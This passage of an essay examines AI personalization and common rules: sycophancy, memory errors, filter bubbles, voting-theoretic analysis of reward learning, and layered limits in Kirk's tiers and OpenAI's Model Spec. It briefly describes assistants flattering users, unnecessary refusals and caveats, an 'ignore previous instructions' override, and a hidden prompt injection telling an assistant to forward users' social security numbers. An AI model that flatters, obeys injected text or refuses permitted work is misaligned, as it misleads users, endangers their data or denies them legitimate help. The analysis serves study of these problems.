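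Memory could make this worse, because the assistant would know what Ben already believes. OpenAI reported that memory had increased the effects of flattery in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. A developer could test this by asking the same factual questions with and without a user's memory and counting how often the assistant changes a correct answer to suit the user.

Conspicuously mentioning a user's interests is a milder way for an assistant to try to please. Zhang and colleagues found that several models gave higher ratings to answers with phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning", while human judges' ratings differed by only 0.03 points on a five-point scale. A developer who relies on a model to judge personalization may therefore end up with an assistant that mentions users' interests without serving those users better.

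### Wrong guesses about the user

An assistant with a memory can also record false facts about its user. Zhang and colleagues had a model extract facts about users from real conversations, then asked human judges to check them. When the judges had doubts, the most common reason (54% of cases) was that the model had generalized too far, for example by concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. In another 16%, the model had treated details of the task as facts about the user. For example, when one user asked for a fictional cover letter, the model recorded the applicant's five years in marketing as the user's own.

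Real conversations caused more errors than the simulated ones researchers often use, and the share of facts that judges accepted without reservation was 22 percentage points lower. But many errors were easy to correct. In a trial with 250 facts, acceptance rose from 58% to over 90% when a small model trained to spot doubtful facts flagged them for revision.

Correct facts about a user can also mislead an assistant if it uses them where they aren't relevant. The human judges thought about 20% of the facts they saw were relevant to the question, while the language models selected 40–60%. One small model selected a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question. If an assistant knows that Chloe is a nurse and assumes she wants technical answers about her own illness, it treats her as a typical nurse when she may want to be treated as a worried patient.

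Methods that learn from comparisons can stereotype users without recording any facts about them, because they fill gaps in one user's data with patterns from other people. Suppose 90 of every 100 users who choose short answers also prefer informal ones. A method that assumes Ana does too will probably be right, but the same assumption will give one in ten of these users a tone they dislike, and they may not know why. The survey test of the competition result has a similar weakness. It treats each demographic group as one user, so it can't show whether a conservative who disagrees with most conservatives would be well served.

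An assistant that knows nothing about its users also makes assumptions. Gârbacea notes that models asked what a wedding looks like default to Western conventions. A user in Lagos could correct this with one sentence in her settings. Personalization is therefore less likely to stereotype people when it relies on what they say about themselves and lets them see and change what the system has inferred.

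### Seeing less than the user would choose

A personalized assistant can narrow what somebody sees even if it has judged their preferences correctly. Suppose Ben prefers political news to science 55% of the time. An assistant that always picks the topic he prefers more often will give him politics every day. Because he no longer sees any science, he can't show by his choices that he misses it or that his interests have changed.

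An assistant may also learn that Ben likes answers that support his views on tax, and stop mentioning good arguments against them. Gârbacea considers filter bubbles and "value lock-in", in which a system holds people to their past preferences, to be real but manageable risks of personalization.

It is uncertain how much personalization narrows what users see. Zhang and colleagues studied only the next answer a user would receive, not what the user would see over several months. Their finding that models use too many facts about people suggests that answers may become narrower than users want. But a shared assistant that describes every wedding as a Western one also narrows what its users see, and users of a personalized assistant can get opposing arguments by asking for them.

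The way the assistant learns also matters. Shenfeld and colleagues' method chooses pairs of answers for which it can't predict the user's preference. If a developer kept doing this after the first 15 comparisons, Ben would occasionally see a science story and could choose it. To measure any narrowing, the developer could randomly assign consenting users to assistants with and without personalization for a few months and record the range of topics and arguments they see. The developer could then ask users whether they would have wanted to see what the assistant left out.

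## Combining people's views where one rule must bind all

The developer needs a common rule for what an assistant may write about people other than the user, because it can't leave this to each user's settings. Even after excluding objections based only on disapproval, the developer has to choose whose views count and how to combine them.

### Who has a say

Suppose a permissive rule on writing about private individuals gives each of 95 users one point of welfare and takes 40 points from each of the five people they write about. If all 100 vote in their own interest, the rule passes by 95 votes to 5, and total welfare falls by 105 points.

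If only the 95 users voted, the rule would pass 95 to 0. Giving the five non-users a vote would record their objection but not change the outcome. Consulting them, as some developers have consulted the public, might achieve more if the users listened, but 46 users would have to change sides to produce a majority against the rule.

Weighting each vote by what the voter stands to gain or lose reverses the result, with 200 points against the permissive rule and 95 for it. This amounts to maximising total welfare, so it protects the five only while few users benefit from the rule. A popular assistant has millions of users, and the rule would win by one point with just 201 users in favour.

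A right to refuse would protect the five no matter how many users there were, because the assistant could not apply the permissive rule to anyone who had not agreed to it. But if one of the five is a landlord who keeps his tenants' deposits, this right would also let him block true reports of what he did. A narrower right could cover invented claims and intimate details, and leave well-sourced facts to some other procedure.

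The vote goes wrong partly because people know whether they would gain or lose from the rule. If all 100 had the same 5% chance of being written about, each would expect to lose 1.05 points and all would reject the rule. In reality, some people face much more risk than others, and anyone who put their own risk below about 2.4% would still vote for it.

Developers who train an assistant on human comparisons decide who has a say when they recruit the people who compare answers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, by Wojtowicz and colleagues, presents a model in which pooled training affects everyone's expected welfare as if the assistant picked one of these people at random for each request and did what that person would choose. If the 100 people above did the comparing, and each always chose the rule that benefits them, the assistant would follow the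 permissive rule 95% of the time. Counting each of the five people's comparisons 40 times would cut that to 32%. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that whoever sets such weights has a lot of power, and they leave it to governance to decide who that should be.

### How reward learning counts votes

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues, explains that fitting one reward model to many people's comparisons closely resembles using Borda's voting rule. With three options, this rule gives two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a third.

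Suppose 100 people rank three rules for what an AI assistant should do when asked to write about a private individual. It could refuse, write only facts that have a source, or write anything.

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Refuse | Sourced facts | Anything |
| 40 | Anything | Sourced facts | Refuse |
| 15 | Sourced facts | Anything | Refuse |

Refusing scores 90, sourced facts 115 and anything 95. Sourced facts wins, although only 15 people rank it first, because nobody ranks it last. Borda's rule tends to favour options that most people can accept over options that some love and others hate. Critics say this rewards blandness.

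An option's Borda score is also the number of times it would win if all 100 people compared it with each of the other options. "Sourced facts" beats "refusing" 55 times and "anything" 60 times, for a score of 115. Reward models learn from comparisons of pairs, so this is the version of the score that matters for them.

The theorem that links the two covers the answers to a single prompt, and it has these conditions:

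- The developer knows exactly what share of people prefer each answer to each other answer.
- Both answers in every comparison come independently from the same distribution.
- The reward model can give each answer any score, whatever it gives the others.
- Some set of finite scores fits the comparisons best.

Under these conditions, a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks the answers in the order of their Borda scores, which give more weight to comparisons with answers that appear more often.

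The proof starts from the best-fitting scores, where no small change to any score improves the fit. Write σ for the Bradley-Terry curve, which turns a lead in score into a probability of winning. For every answer y, the best fit then requires

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of the share of people who prefer y to z

where z is a randomly drawn opponent. The right-hand side is y's Borda score, expressed as a share. The left-hand side is the win rate that the model predicts for y, and it rises whenever r(y) rises. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward, and the reverse.

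In the example, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.20 for "sourced facts", −0.07 for "anything" and −0.13 for "refusing". The model predicts that "sourced facts" beats "refusing" 58% of the time and "anything" 57% of the time. The true figures are 55% and 60%, so each prediction is off by 3 points, but their total is correct.

Reinforcement learning can magnify these small gaps. In the standard formula, the trained assistant's chance of giving an answer is proportional to its original chance multiplied by exp(β × reward), where a larger β means stronger optimization. If the assistant originally follows each of the three rules equally often, then after training it follows the sourced-facts rule 40% of the time when β is 1 and 91% when β is 10.

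Real reward models break the condition that each answer's score can be set independently. They compute every score from the same parameters, so raising one answer's score moves others too. Ge and colleagues, as described by Halpern and colleagues, proved that a reward model that is linear in fixed features can rank answer A above answer B even when everyone prefers B. The model has to fit all the comparisons at once, and it may get a unanimous one wrong in order to fit others that affect the total error more. Every standard voting rule avoids this mistake.

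### A near copy that changes the winner

Suppose the developer adds a fourth rule that is almost identical to "anything" but worded slightly worse, and everybody ranks it just below the original. With four options, a first place is worth three points.

| Option | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 90 | 135 |
| Sourced facts | 115 | 175 |
| Anything | 95 | 195 |
| Near copy of "anything" | – | 95 |

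"Anything" now wins, though nobody has changed how they rank the original three options. It gains 100 points because all 100 people prefer it to its copy, while "sourced facts" gains only 60. Borda's rule therefore fails Arrow's requirement that the ranking of two options depend only on how people rank those two.

Near copies are common in training data because developers sample candidate answers from a language model, which often produces the same answer in several wordings. The number of versions depends largely on chance.

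The size of the effect depends on how people compare the copies. If they couldn't tell them apart and chose at random, "anything" would score 145 and sourced facts would still win with 175. "Anything" takes the lead only if more than 80 of the 100 prefer it to its copy. The problem is that a trivial preference about wording counts as much as a strong preference about privacy.

Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues, which reduces an answer's weight as the number of answers close to it grows. If the two versions of "anything" each counted half, the original would win only if more than 90 people preferred it. This helps, but all 100 people prefer the original here, so it still wins. The method's guarantee assumes that people's comparisons change gradually as answers change, so that people split almost evenly between near copies. The developer also has to define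 which answers count as close.

Training on the majority's choice alone gives a different result, because it replaces Borda's rule with one that counts how many pairwise contests an option wins. Sourced facts beats all three of its rivals, so the near copy makes no difference. But this method treats a 51 to 49 majority the same as a 95 to 5 one, so it discards even more of what people said.

### Welfare that comparisons hide

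A comparison shows which option somebody prefers but not by how much. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much welfare can be lost as a result, using an idea they trace to Procaccia and Rosenschein's 2006 work on voting. For every pattern of individual welfare that could have produced the comparisons, they divide the best achievable average welfare by the average that the training method delivers. The method's distortion is the largest of these ratios, so a distortion of 1 would mean that no welfare is ever lost.

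We can apply this to the 95 users and the five people they write about by measuring everyone's welfare on a scale from 0 to 1. Each user gets 0.025 under the permissive rule and 0 under the strict one, while each of the five gets 0 under the permissive rule and 1 under the strict one. Total welfare is 2.375 under the permissive rule and 5 under the strict one, which is about 2.1 times as much.

Whether comparisons reveal this loss depends on how inconsistent people are. Suppose somebody whose welfare is higher by d under one rule chooses it with probability σ(ηd), so that a larger η means more consistent choices. If η is 1, users choose the permissive rule 50.6% of the time and the five choose it 27% of the time. The permissive rule's overall share is 49.4%, so the strict rule narrowly wins. If η is 100, users choose the permissive rule 92% of the time and the five almost never do. Its overall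 share is then 88%, and the comparisons no longer show that the five have much more at stake.

The known bounds therefore get worse as η grows. For large η:

| Method | Distortion in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Any method that uses one comparison per person | At least about η/2 |
| Reward learning, with no penalty for changing the model | At least about η, and at most a multiple of η² |
| Maximal lotteries | At most about η/2 |

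In practice, RLHF includes a penalty that keeps the trained assistant close to the original model. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gölz and colleagues showed that, with this penalty, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with η.

Oko and colleagues give a more favourable verdict in their paper, whose title ends "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner". They analyse RLHF with clipping, which limits how extreme a reward can be, and also concentrate on a mismatch between the answers in the training data and the answers the model gave before RLHF. The near copy shows why such a mismatch can matter, since an answer's reward depends on which other answers it was compared with. If people compare a different mix of answers from the one the assistant produces, the rewards measure how well an answer does against the wrong mix.

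A worst-case bound doesn't show how much welfare a typical assistant loses, so Gölz and colleagues' exponential bound is a weaker objection to RLHF than it sounds. But both groups of researchers average welfare over users, so neither result, favourable or not, applies to the five people in the example unless the developer counts them too.

Developers can also collect better information. With one comparison per person, they can't tell a group of indifferent people from one evenly split between strong views. If each person makes the same comparison twice, indifferent people contradict themselves half the time, while those with strong views rarely do. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how preferences are distributed in a population. Asking people to choose the best of three answers or recording how long they take to decide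 can also help.

### Choosing by lottery

The maximal lotteries in the table above give each answer a probability instead of picking a single winner. One lottery beats another if, averaged over random draws from each, the population prefers its answers. A lottery is maximal if no single answer or other lottery beats it.

When one option beats every other, the maximal lottery always picks it. In the earlier example, it would pick sourced facts, with or without the near copy. When majorities form a cycle, the lottery chooses among the options at random, with probabilities set by the margins. Suppose that among 100 people, refusing beats writing sourced facts by 20 votes, writing sourced facts beats writing anything by 10, and writing anything beats refusing by 30. The lottery then picks refusing one time in six, sourced facts half the time and writing anything one time in three. Against refusing,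 for instance, sourced facts lose by 20 votes half the time and writing anything wins by 30 a third of the time, so the average margin is zero. The average margin is also zero against each of the other two options.

Developers can apply this to a language model with Nash learning from human feedback, which skips the reward model and trains the assistant against versions of itself, rewarding it when people would prefer its answer. The method approaches the same kind of lottery. Its guarantee still holds when training penalises moving away from the original model, but only in comparison with assistants that have moved no further.

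A lottery is a poor way to set limits on what an assistant may do, though it may be a fair way to settle a disagreement about style. If the assistant draws afresh for every request, a user who wants invented gossip about a neighbour can keep asking until a draw allows it. With a one-in-three chance each time, at least one of five attempts will succeed 87% of the time. The developer could hold the lottery once and fix the result for everybody, but people may not accept a rule about their privacy that came from a single draw. Adding near copies of an option can also shift the probabilities, however similar the copies are.

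### Capping each person's loss

Instead of choosing a voting rule, a developer can estimate each person's preferences and look for the behaviour that gives the highest average welfare without reducing anyone's welfare too much. Wojtowicz and colleagues make this calculation manageable by summarizing an assistant's behaviour in a short list of numbers called its impact vector.

Imagine two equally common kinds of request, and for each a fuller and a shorter answer. When the request is about a public event, the fuller answer has two more units of useful detail. When it is about a private person, the fuller answer has two more units of detail and also four units of exposure. The impact vector has one number for detail and one for exposure. To find each, take the difference between the two answers, multiply it by the probability of giving the fuller answer minus a half, and average over the requests.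 In symbols,

ψ = average over requests of (features of fuller answer − features of shorter answer) × (p − ½)

Subtracting a half means that zero represents an assistant that chooses between the answers by tossing a coin. An assistant that always gives the fuller answer has an impact of 1 on detail and 1 on exposure.

A person's welfare is then a weighted sum of these numbers. Suppose 80 users each gain one point per unit of detail, and the 20 people they write about each lose one point per unit of exposure. If the AI always gives the fuller answer, each user scores 1 and each person written about scores −1, so the average is 0.6, the highest possible. The table shows what happens when the developer sets a minimum score for everyone written about.

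| Minimum for people written about | Fuller answers about private people | Each user | Each person written about | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.6 |
| −0.2 | 60% | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

In every row the assistant still gives full answers about public events, since these harm nobody.

Because welfare is a linear function of the impact vector, each minimum is a linear constraint, and standard software can find the best assistant even with thousands of people. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that setting a minimum has the same effect as giving extra weight to those who would otherwise fall below it. In this example, the minimum of −0.2 is equivalent to doubling the total weight of the people written about from 0.2 to 0.4. At that weight, their losses from further exposure exactly offset the users' gains.

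A minimum of zero only ensures that nobody does worse than under an assistant that tosses a coin, which would still expose private people half the time. To prevent this altogether, the developer has to set private people's minimum at 1, which effectively gives them a right not to be exposed. If users also had a minimum of 0.5, no assistant could satisfy both minimums, and the developer would have to decide which one to lower.

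Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest other limits. One caps each person's loss at a fixed share of the most they could gain. Another, which they call public spirit, allows a person to bear a larger loss if the average gain is large enough. If no one's loss could exceed the average gain, the assistant in the example could give fuller answers about private people 75% of the time. Each person written about would lose half a point, and average welfare would be half a point higher than with the coin-tossing assistant.

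### Results from four datasets

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their method to four collections of real choices. In the first, people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The second records the choices of 19 people involved in 412 Food Rescue, a programme that distributes donated food. The third is Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. In the fourth, 2,387 people from Community Alignment compared language models' answers.

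One analysis compared the highest possible average welfare with the welfare from following a randomly chosen participant on each question. Pooled training comes close to this random method when people choose decisively and the same people judge every question.

| Dataset | Average gap between majority and minority | Welfare lost by following a random participant |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 66 points | 15.7% |
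| Community Alignment | 60 points | 26.0% |
| 412 Food Rescue | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 41 points | 41.8% |

A gap of 66 points means the average question divided people 83% to 17%. The loss grows as people become more divided, and even in the kidney data it is about a sixth of the achievable welfare.

The Moral Machine figure may be too high, because errors in estimating preferences can make people look more divided than they are. The estimated preferences predicted only 60% of participants' other choices in that dataset, compared with 88% in the kidney data. The assumption that preferences are linear seems to matter less. When the researchers allowed for curved preferences, relying on the linear version lost at most 4% of welfare in any dataset.

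On Community Alignment, some participants did worse than they would have with a coin toss, whether the assistant maximized average welfare, used pooled training or followed a random participant. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of welfare removed these losses but lowered the average, and higher minimums lowered it further. Most of the reduction came from protecting a small number of people. It may be justified to protect somebody whom the assistant exposes to strangers, but less obviously to protect somebody with unusual tastes in prose.

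The data can't show how well such limits protect third parties. The kidney study counts a participant's "welfare" as higher when the algorithm picks the patient that participant would pick, and it leaves out the patients' own welfare. A cap on losses would therefore protect people who disagree with the decision, but the patient who goes without a kidney might not be one of them.

### Why people might exaggerate

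Methods that account for how much people care give them a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the developer asks the 95 users and the five people they write about what the permissive rule is worth to them, and adopts it if the mean answer is above zero. If everyone is honest, the mean is −1.05 and the rule fails. But if a single user claims to gain 107 points instead of one, the mean rises just above zero and the developer adopts the rule.

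With the median, this lie would achieve nothing, as in the earlier example of Chloe's answer length. But the median answer is 1, so the permissive rule passes even when everyone is honest. The median resists exaggeration because it doesn't depend on how strongly people feel, which is also why it can't protect a small group with a lot to lose. It works better for questions like answer length, where people at both extremes have similar amounts at stake.

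The same trade-off appears in training. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if people's comparisons reflect how strongly they feel, anyone can gain influence by choosing as if they felt more strongly, and the more they exaggerate, the more they gain. If everyone picks the side they favour every time, no one can exaggerate further, and each person does best by answering honestly. Following a random participant has the same advantage, but in the worst case, when a majority with weak preferences faces a few people with strong ones, it can lose almost all the achievable welfare.

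Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a training method, the Median of MLEs, that estimates each person's preferences separately and then takes a median. Under this method, people have little to gain from misreporting their preferences. In the first version of their paper, Wojtowicz and colleagues wrote that misreporting was not yet a major problem for chatbots, but they expected it to grow as AI systems make more consequential decisions.

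Economists have a way to use the mean while discouraging lies. Anyone whose answer changes the result must pay what the others lose by the change. The user who claimed 107 points would have to pay 106 for a benefit worth one. But if all 95 users agreed to claim three points each, the rule would pass by 85 points, and nobody would pay anything because no single answer would have changed the result.

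People can also exploit caps on losses by exaggerating. In the example with a minimum of −0.2, people who claimed to lose two points per unit of exposure instead of one would cut their true loss to 0.1. Setting the cap as a share of each person's largest possible gain avoids this problem, because doubling every stated gain and loss also doubles the cap. People could still claim to dislike things that don't bother them.

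A developer can avoid relying on such claims by basing the protection on what the assistant produces. If the rule forbids invented accusations against named private individuals, each of the five gets the same protection whether they say they would lose 40 points or 4,000.

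## Writing the limits and checking where they fall

A rule against invented accusations has to work in an assistant that many businesses adapt and many people use. At least four parties influence how the assistant behaves. Under bounded personalization, the law rules out some behaviours, the developer that trains the model rules out more, any business that builds a product on it can narrow what is left, and the user chooses among the remaining options.

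Suppose people use an assistant to write reviews of plumbers. The law forbids damaging lies about a named plumber. The developer also forbids the assistant to invent any facts about a real person. A home-repairs website allows reviews only of jobs its customers have paid for. Each customer then chooses whether their review is blunt or polite.

The lower layers can't easily fix mistakes made in the upper ones. If the developer's limit is too strict, neither the website nor Ana can relax it. If it is too loose, the website can tighten it, but has little reason to when the person harmed is a plumber who isn't its customer.

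### Kirk and colleagues' three tiers

*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) proposed a layered scheme before companies offered personalized chatbots on a large scale. It distinguishes the model provider, which makes the language model available, from the application provider, which builds a product with it. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

| Tier | Who decides | What it covers | Examples |
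|---|---|---|---|
| One: immutable restrictions | The law, which the model provider must put into effect | Answers that are very likely to be illegal | Terrorist content, threats of violence |
| Two: optional restrictions and requirements | The model provider or the application provider | Whatever either company chooses to forbid or require | A company's style guide, several viewpoints on legalizing cannabis |
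| Three: tailored requirements | The user | Personal preferences within the first two tiers | A rude or sarcastic tone |

A lower tier cannot override a higher one. The assistant should mostly refuse requests that break a Tier One rule, but it could answer a Tier Two request with a warning or an offer of support.

A restriction forbids the assistant from doing something, whereas a requirement obliges it to do something. An assistant can satisfy any restriction by refusing to answer. A guarantee that everyone gets the same standard of legal help therefore has to be a requirement, since refusing to help would break it.

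Kirk and colleagues also distinguish which behaviours users may change from how far they may change them. They suggest, for example, that an assistant might express different political views for different users, but only within liberal democratic values, which would exclude fascism.

The scheme is clearer about who decides than about what they should decide. Kirk and colleagues put illegal content in Tier One but otherwise leave open which principles should fill the tiers. Legality is an imperfect guide to how content affects other people. A fake picture of a real woman in a bikini may be lawful, in which case Tier Two makes protecting her optional. Ann's private blasphemous story harms nobody else, but it could fall under Tier One in a country where blasphemy is a crime.

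A developer could instead sort behaviours by whom they affect. Serious harm to people who haven't agreed to it would go in the first tier even if no law covers it, and independent choices would go in the third. A company would still have to obey a blasphemy law, but the sorting would show that it was restricting Ann because the law required it and not because her story harmed anyone.

The scheme also assumes that providers act in good faith or that somebody regulates them. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails when people can download a model and run it themselves. OpenAI released two such models in August 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Anyone who runs a copy takes over much of the provider's role and can try to train away the model's limits.

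### The levels in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI (2025) describes a more detailed set of layers in the Model Spec, the public document on how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. One level belongs to developers, OpenAI's term for the businesses and programmers that build on its models.

| Level | Where the instructions come from | Who can override them |
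|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec | Nobody, in any conversation |
| System | OpenAI | Only OpenAI |
| Developer | The business customer, or defaults in the Model Spec | OpenAI; the business can replace the defaults |
| User | The user, or defaults in the Model Spec | OpenAI and the business; the user can replace the defaults |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Model Spec | Anyone above, even without saying so |

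For example, the assistant has a guideline against swearing. A user who asks it to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly set that guideline aside. A business can also restrict its users. If a tutoring company tells the assistant to give a pupil only hints, the pupil can't get the full solution by telling it to ignore previous instructions.

OpenAI puts as many instructions as it can at the guideline level, to give users control and avoid paternalism. It commits to never letting personalization in ChatGPT and its other consumer products override anything above that level. Business customers don't have to make the same commitment, though OpenAI encourages them to.

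This seems to clash with the rule that users can replace user-level defaults. The two are compatible if "personalization" means what the assistant infers about someone, not what they ask for. An assistant could then learn from Ben's history that he likes swearing, but would need an explicit instruction from him before it dropped a user-level default. That would be sensible, because language models often draw wrong conclusions about people from their conversations.

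### The same request under both schemes

Kirk and colleagues say that if the model provider forbids bomb-making advice at Tier One, a user can't personalize the assistant to give it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives the same result for a bomb-making request, because hard safety boundaries take priority over what the user asks for. In the post's contrasting example, a user asks the assistant to "roast" them, and it should generally do so because the request takes priority over its rule against abuse.

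The roast is harmless partly because the user is its target. If Ben asks for a roast of a colleague and posts it in the office chat, the colleague hasn't agreed to be roasted. The developer therefore needs to distinguish insults by their target. It could let users waive protection from insults aimed at themselves and keep a separate rule for insults aimed at others.

Another of OpenAI's examples involves a third party more directly. A business tells the assistant that it is a library service and may print any book in full, and a user asks for the text of a children's story. Both want the assistant to comply, but it should refuse and offer a summary, because a rule protecting authors outranks their instructions. The author isn't in the conversation, so without the rule nobody there would have a reason to protect her.

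### What people outside the conversation get

Root rules mostly forbid behaviour that could contribute to catastrophe, cause direct physical harm, break the law or undermine the levels of authority. OpenAI also lists uses it will never allow, including persecution and mass surveillance. Many of these limits protect people who aren't users.

Other provisions apply when the assistant acts for somebody. It should prefer methods that it can easily reverse and that cause little disruption to users and non-users. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, it can suggest how to approach the conversation but must never message the colleague on its own initiative. It should also consider the likely preferences of third parties when it interprets an instruction.

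But third parties have no level of authority. Suppose Leo writes to Marta, "Please don't let your assistant keep notes about me", and she pastes his message into a conversation. Under the Model Spec, quoted text has no authority. Leo's wishes can affect how the assistant understands what Marta wants, but only Marta, the business or OpenAI can make them an instruction.

If anyone whose words appeared in a conversation could give orders, a stranger could take control of Marta's assistant by sending her an email. One of OpenAI's examples is an article on productivity with a hidden instruction to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to an attacker. Because third parties can't give the assistant orders, they need protection in rules that OpenAI writes beforehand, or a way to complain outside the conversation.

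The Model Spec also doesn't treat every effect on others as grounds for refusal. One of its examples is a request for a tobacco company's business plan, where the assistant should offer helpful context without moral judgement. Tobacco harms people other than the user, but a business plan contributes little to that harm, and governments already tax and regulate the product. By refusing, the assistant would act as a second regulator, with less information than governments have and no public mandate.

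Refusals can have external effects too. OpenAI tells its models not to avoid topics in a way that, at scale, might shut some viewpoints out of public life. A resident whose assistant won't help her write a leaflet against a new road can write it herself, but if every resident uses the same assistant, the refusal could weaken one side of a local campaign.

### Who writes and revises the rules

OpenAI writes the Model Spec and decides when to change it. Its release notes record four updates between September 2025 and August 2026:

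| Date | Some of the changes |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Put root rules above system rules, which had previously had equal authority; added principles for assistants that take actions |
| October 2025 | Extended the guidance on mental health; added a root-level section on supporting users' ties to other people |
| December 2025 | Added principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| August 2026 | Clarified the teenage principles and the handling of false premises |

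The first change is that even a system message from OpenAI can no longer switch off a root rule in a conversation, although OpenAI can still rewrite the rule for everyone.

Anyone can read the Model Spec, and OpenAI has given up its copyright in it. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, developers and researchers can freely use and adapt it. A critic can therefore quote the exact rule she objects to and publish her own version, though OpenAI doesn't have to adopt it.

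Besides written rules, the people who compare answers during training also shape an assistant, and there may be very few of them. Kirk and colleagues report that roughly 20 workers supplied 80% of the data in one early project, and five contractors supplied half in another. They call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". If those workers dislike a harmless kind of joke, the assistant may learn to avoid it even though nobody has written a rule against it.

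### Bringing the public in

OpenAI has used public input to revise the Model Spec, through a process it calls Collective Alignment. It credits this process with several of the September 2025 improvements, which were in the sections on limits and on seeking the truth. Whether such a process improves the limits depends on whom the company asks and how it words the questions.

Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people whether an assistant should swear, and 550 say no. This looks like majority support for a common rule. But 500 of them may only mean that they don't want their own assistant to swear, in which case just 50 want to stop anybody else's. The developer can find out by asking about the two separately:

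| For your own assistant | For other people's | What the answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Allow | No objection |
| Refuse | Allow | A matter of taste, which a personal setting can satisfy |
| Allow | Refuse | Other people's use may cost the respondent something, as with self-driving cars |
| Refuse | Refuse | Either harm or disapproval |

For the last two rows, the developer also has to ask what the respondent would lose, as with the blasphemous story and the bomb.

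A representative sample can still include too few of the people most affected. If 2% of the public have appeared in a fake nude picture, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 of them. That is too few to affect a majority or to measure their views well. The margin of error on a percentage would be about 22 points either way, and recruiting 400 of them separately would reduce it to about 5. The developer could then report their answers next to everyone else's instead of averaging them together.

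The developer can't recruit some of the affected people because nobody knows yet who they will be, such as the plumbers whom users will accuse next year. It could instead ask a random group of plumbers, or ask people to judge the rule without knowing whether they will be writing reviews or appearing in them.

### Signs of too much common rule

OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, so a bad answer doesn't necessarily come from a bad rule. For example, a model that refuses to summarize a children's book has misapplied the rule, since OpenAI's own example offers a summary. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that measure how well models follow the Spec. These tests can find a misapplied rule, but a model could pass them all and still follow a rule that is too strict or too loose.

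To find rules that are too strict, a developer can take a random sample of refused requests and ask independent judges whether an answer could have harmed anyone outside the conversation. A rule may be worth keeping even if most of the requests it refuses are harmless. Suppose a million people ask about chemistry and 100 of them want to make a weapon. A filter stops 95 of the 100 and wrongly refuses 1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. Around 99% of its refusals are mistakes, but stopping 95 attempts to make a weapon may justify making 10,000 people look elsewhere for homework help.

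The same error rate would be indefensible in a filter for rude poems. The developer needs to weigh the harm the filter prevents against what people lose when the assistant wrongly refuses them, and ask whether a narrower filter could prevent nearly as much. It should count harm as prevented only where the refusal makes a difference. If the 95 people can find the same instructions in a library, the filter achieves less than it appears to from the figures.

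Average error rates can also hide poor service to minorities. Gârbacea cites a 2023 finding by Santurkar and colleagues that language models' opinions correlated up to 0.3 points more closely with those of liberal, educated and Western people than with those of other groups. This shows that a single standard can fit some groups much better than others, although the study measured whose opinions the models resembled rather than how well they served anyone, and the models are now old.

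A more direct test would give the assistant the same harmless requests in several dialects, or with details that suggest different religions or nationalities. Suppose it refuses 1% of requests in one dialect and 4% in another. Because the requests differ only in wording, the gap can't come from one group asking for more dangerous things, which could explain a gap in refusal rates among real users.

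Users can complain about limits that are too strict. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI responded to users' feedback by releasing a version of GPT-5.3 Instant that it said produced fewer unnecessary dead ends and caveats. But someone harmed by a limit that is too loose may not have an account to send feedback from.

### Signs of too little

Complaints from non-users are the most obvious sign that a limit is too loose, but they can easily undercount the cases. Suppose an assistant produces false accusations about people, and one in ten of those people finds out. If one in five of those who find out complains, ten complaints in a month would suggest about 500 cases. A developer that accepts complaints only from account holders could receive none.

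The number of complaints can also change even if the harm doesn't. A newspaper article may prompt people to check what the assistant writes about them, and some will complain about true statements. The developer can get a steadier measure by regularly sampling answers about identifiable people, checking the claims in them and recording how many are false and damaging.

Automatic monitoring can give an earlier warning. In June 2025, OpenAI released a version of o4-mini that was meant to improve the length of its answers, then withdrew it less than a week later because monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI gave no figures and didn't say whom the flagged content might have harmed, but the episode shows why a developer should watch for external effects even when it changes something as personal as answer length.

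This kind of monitoring finds only what somebody has set it up to find. A filter for violent or sexual content wouldn't detect that 300 replies to a council had become more neutral, or that assistants were booking three restaurant tables for every couple.

Users' individual answers can't show whether they are escalating against each other. Suppose the share of users with tough negotiating assistants rises from 10% to 40% in a year. The users who switched may have discovered that they like bargaining hard, or they may be defending themselves against each other. To find out which, the developer can compare users who met a tough assistant in their first sale with users who met a moderate one. If 30% of the first group switch to a tough setting within a month, compared with 10% of the second, toughness is spreading from user to user. The comparison works only if the matching was close to random,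 since people who sell expensive goods might both meet tougher buyers and have more reason to bargain.

The developer could also ask users who chose the tough setting whether they would give it up if everybody had to. If most say yes, a common limit would give them something they want but can't get by changing their own setting.

Before changing a limit for everybody, the developer can decide which results would make it reverse the change, then run a town-by-town trial like the one for self-driving cars. Such a trial isn't suitable for harms like non-consensual nude pictures, because the trial itself would create victims.

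### Private rules and the freedom to leave

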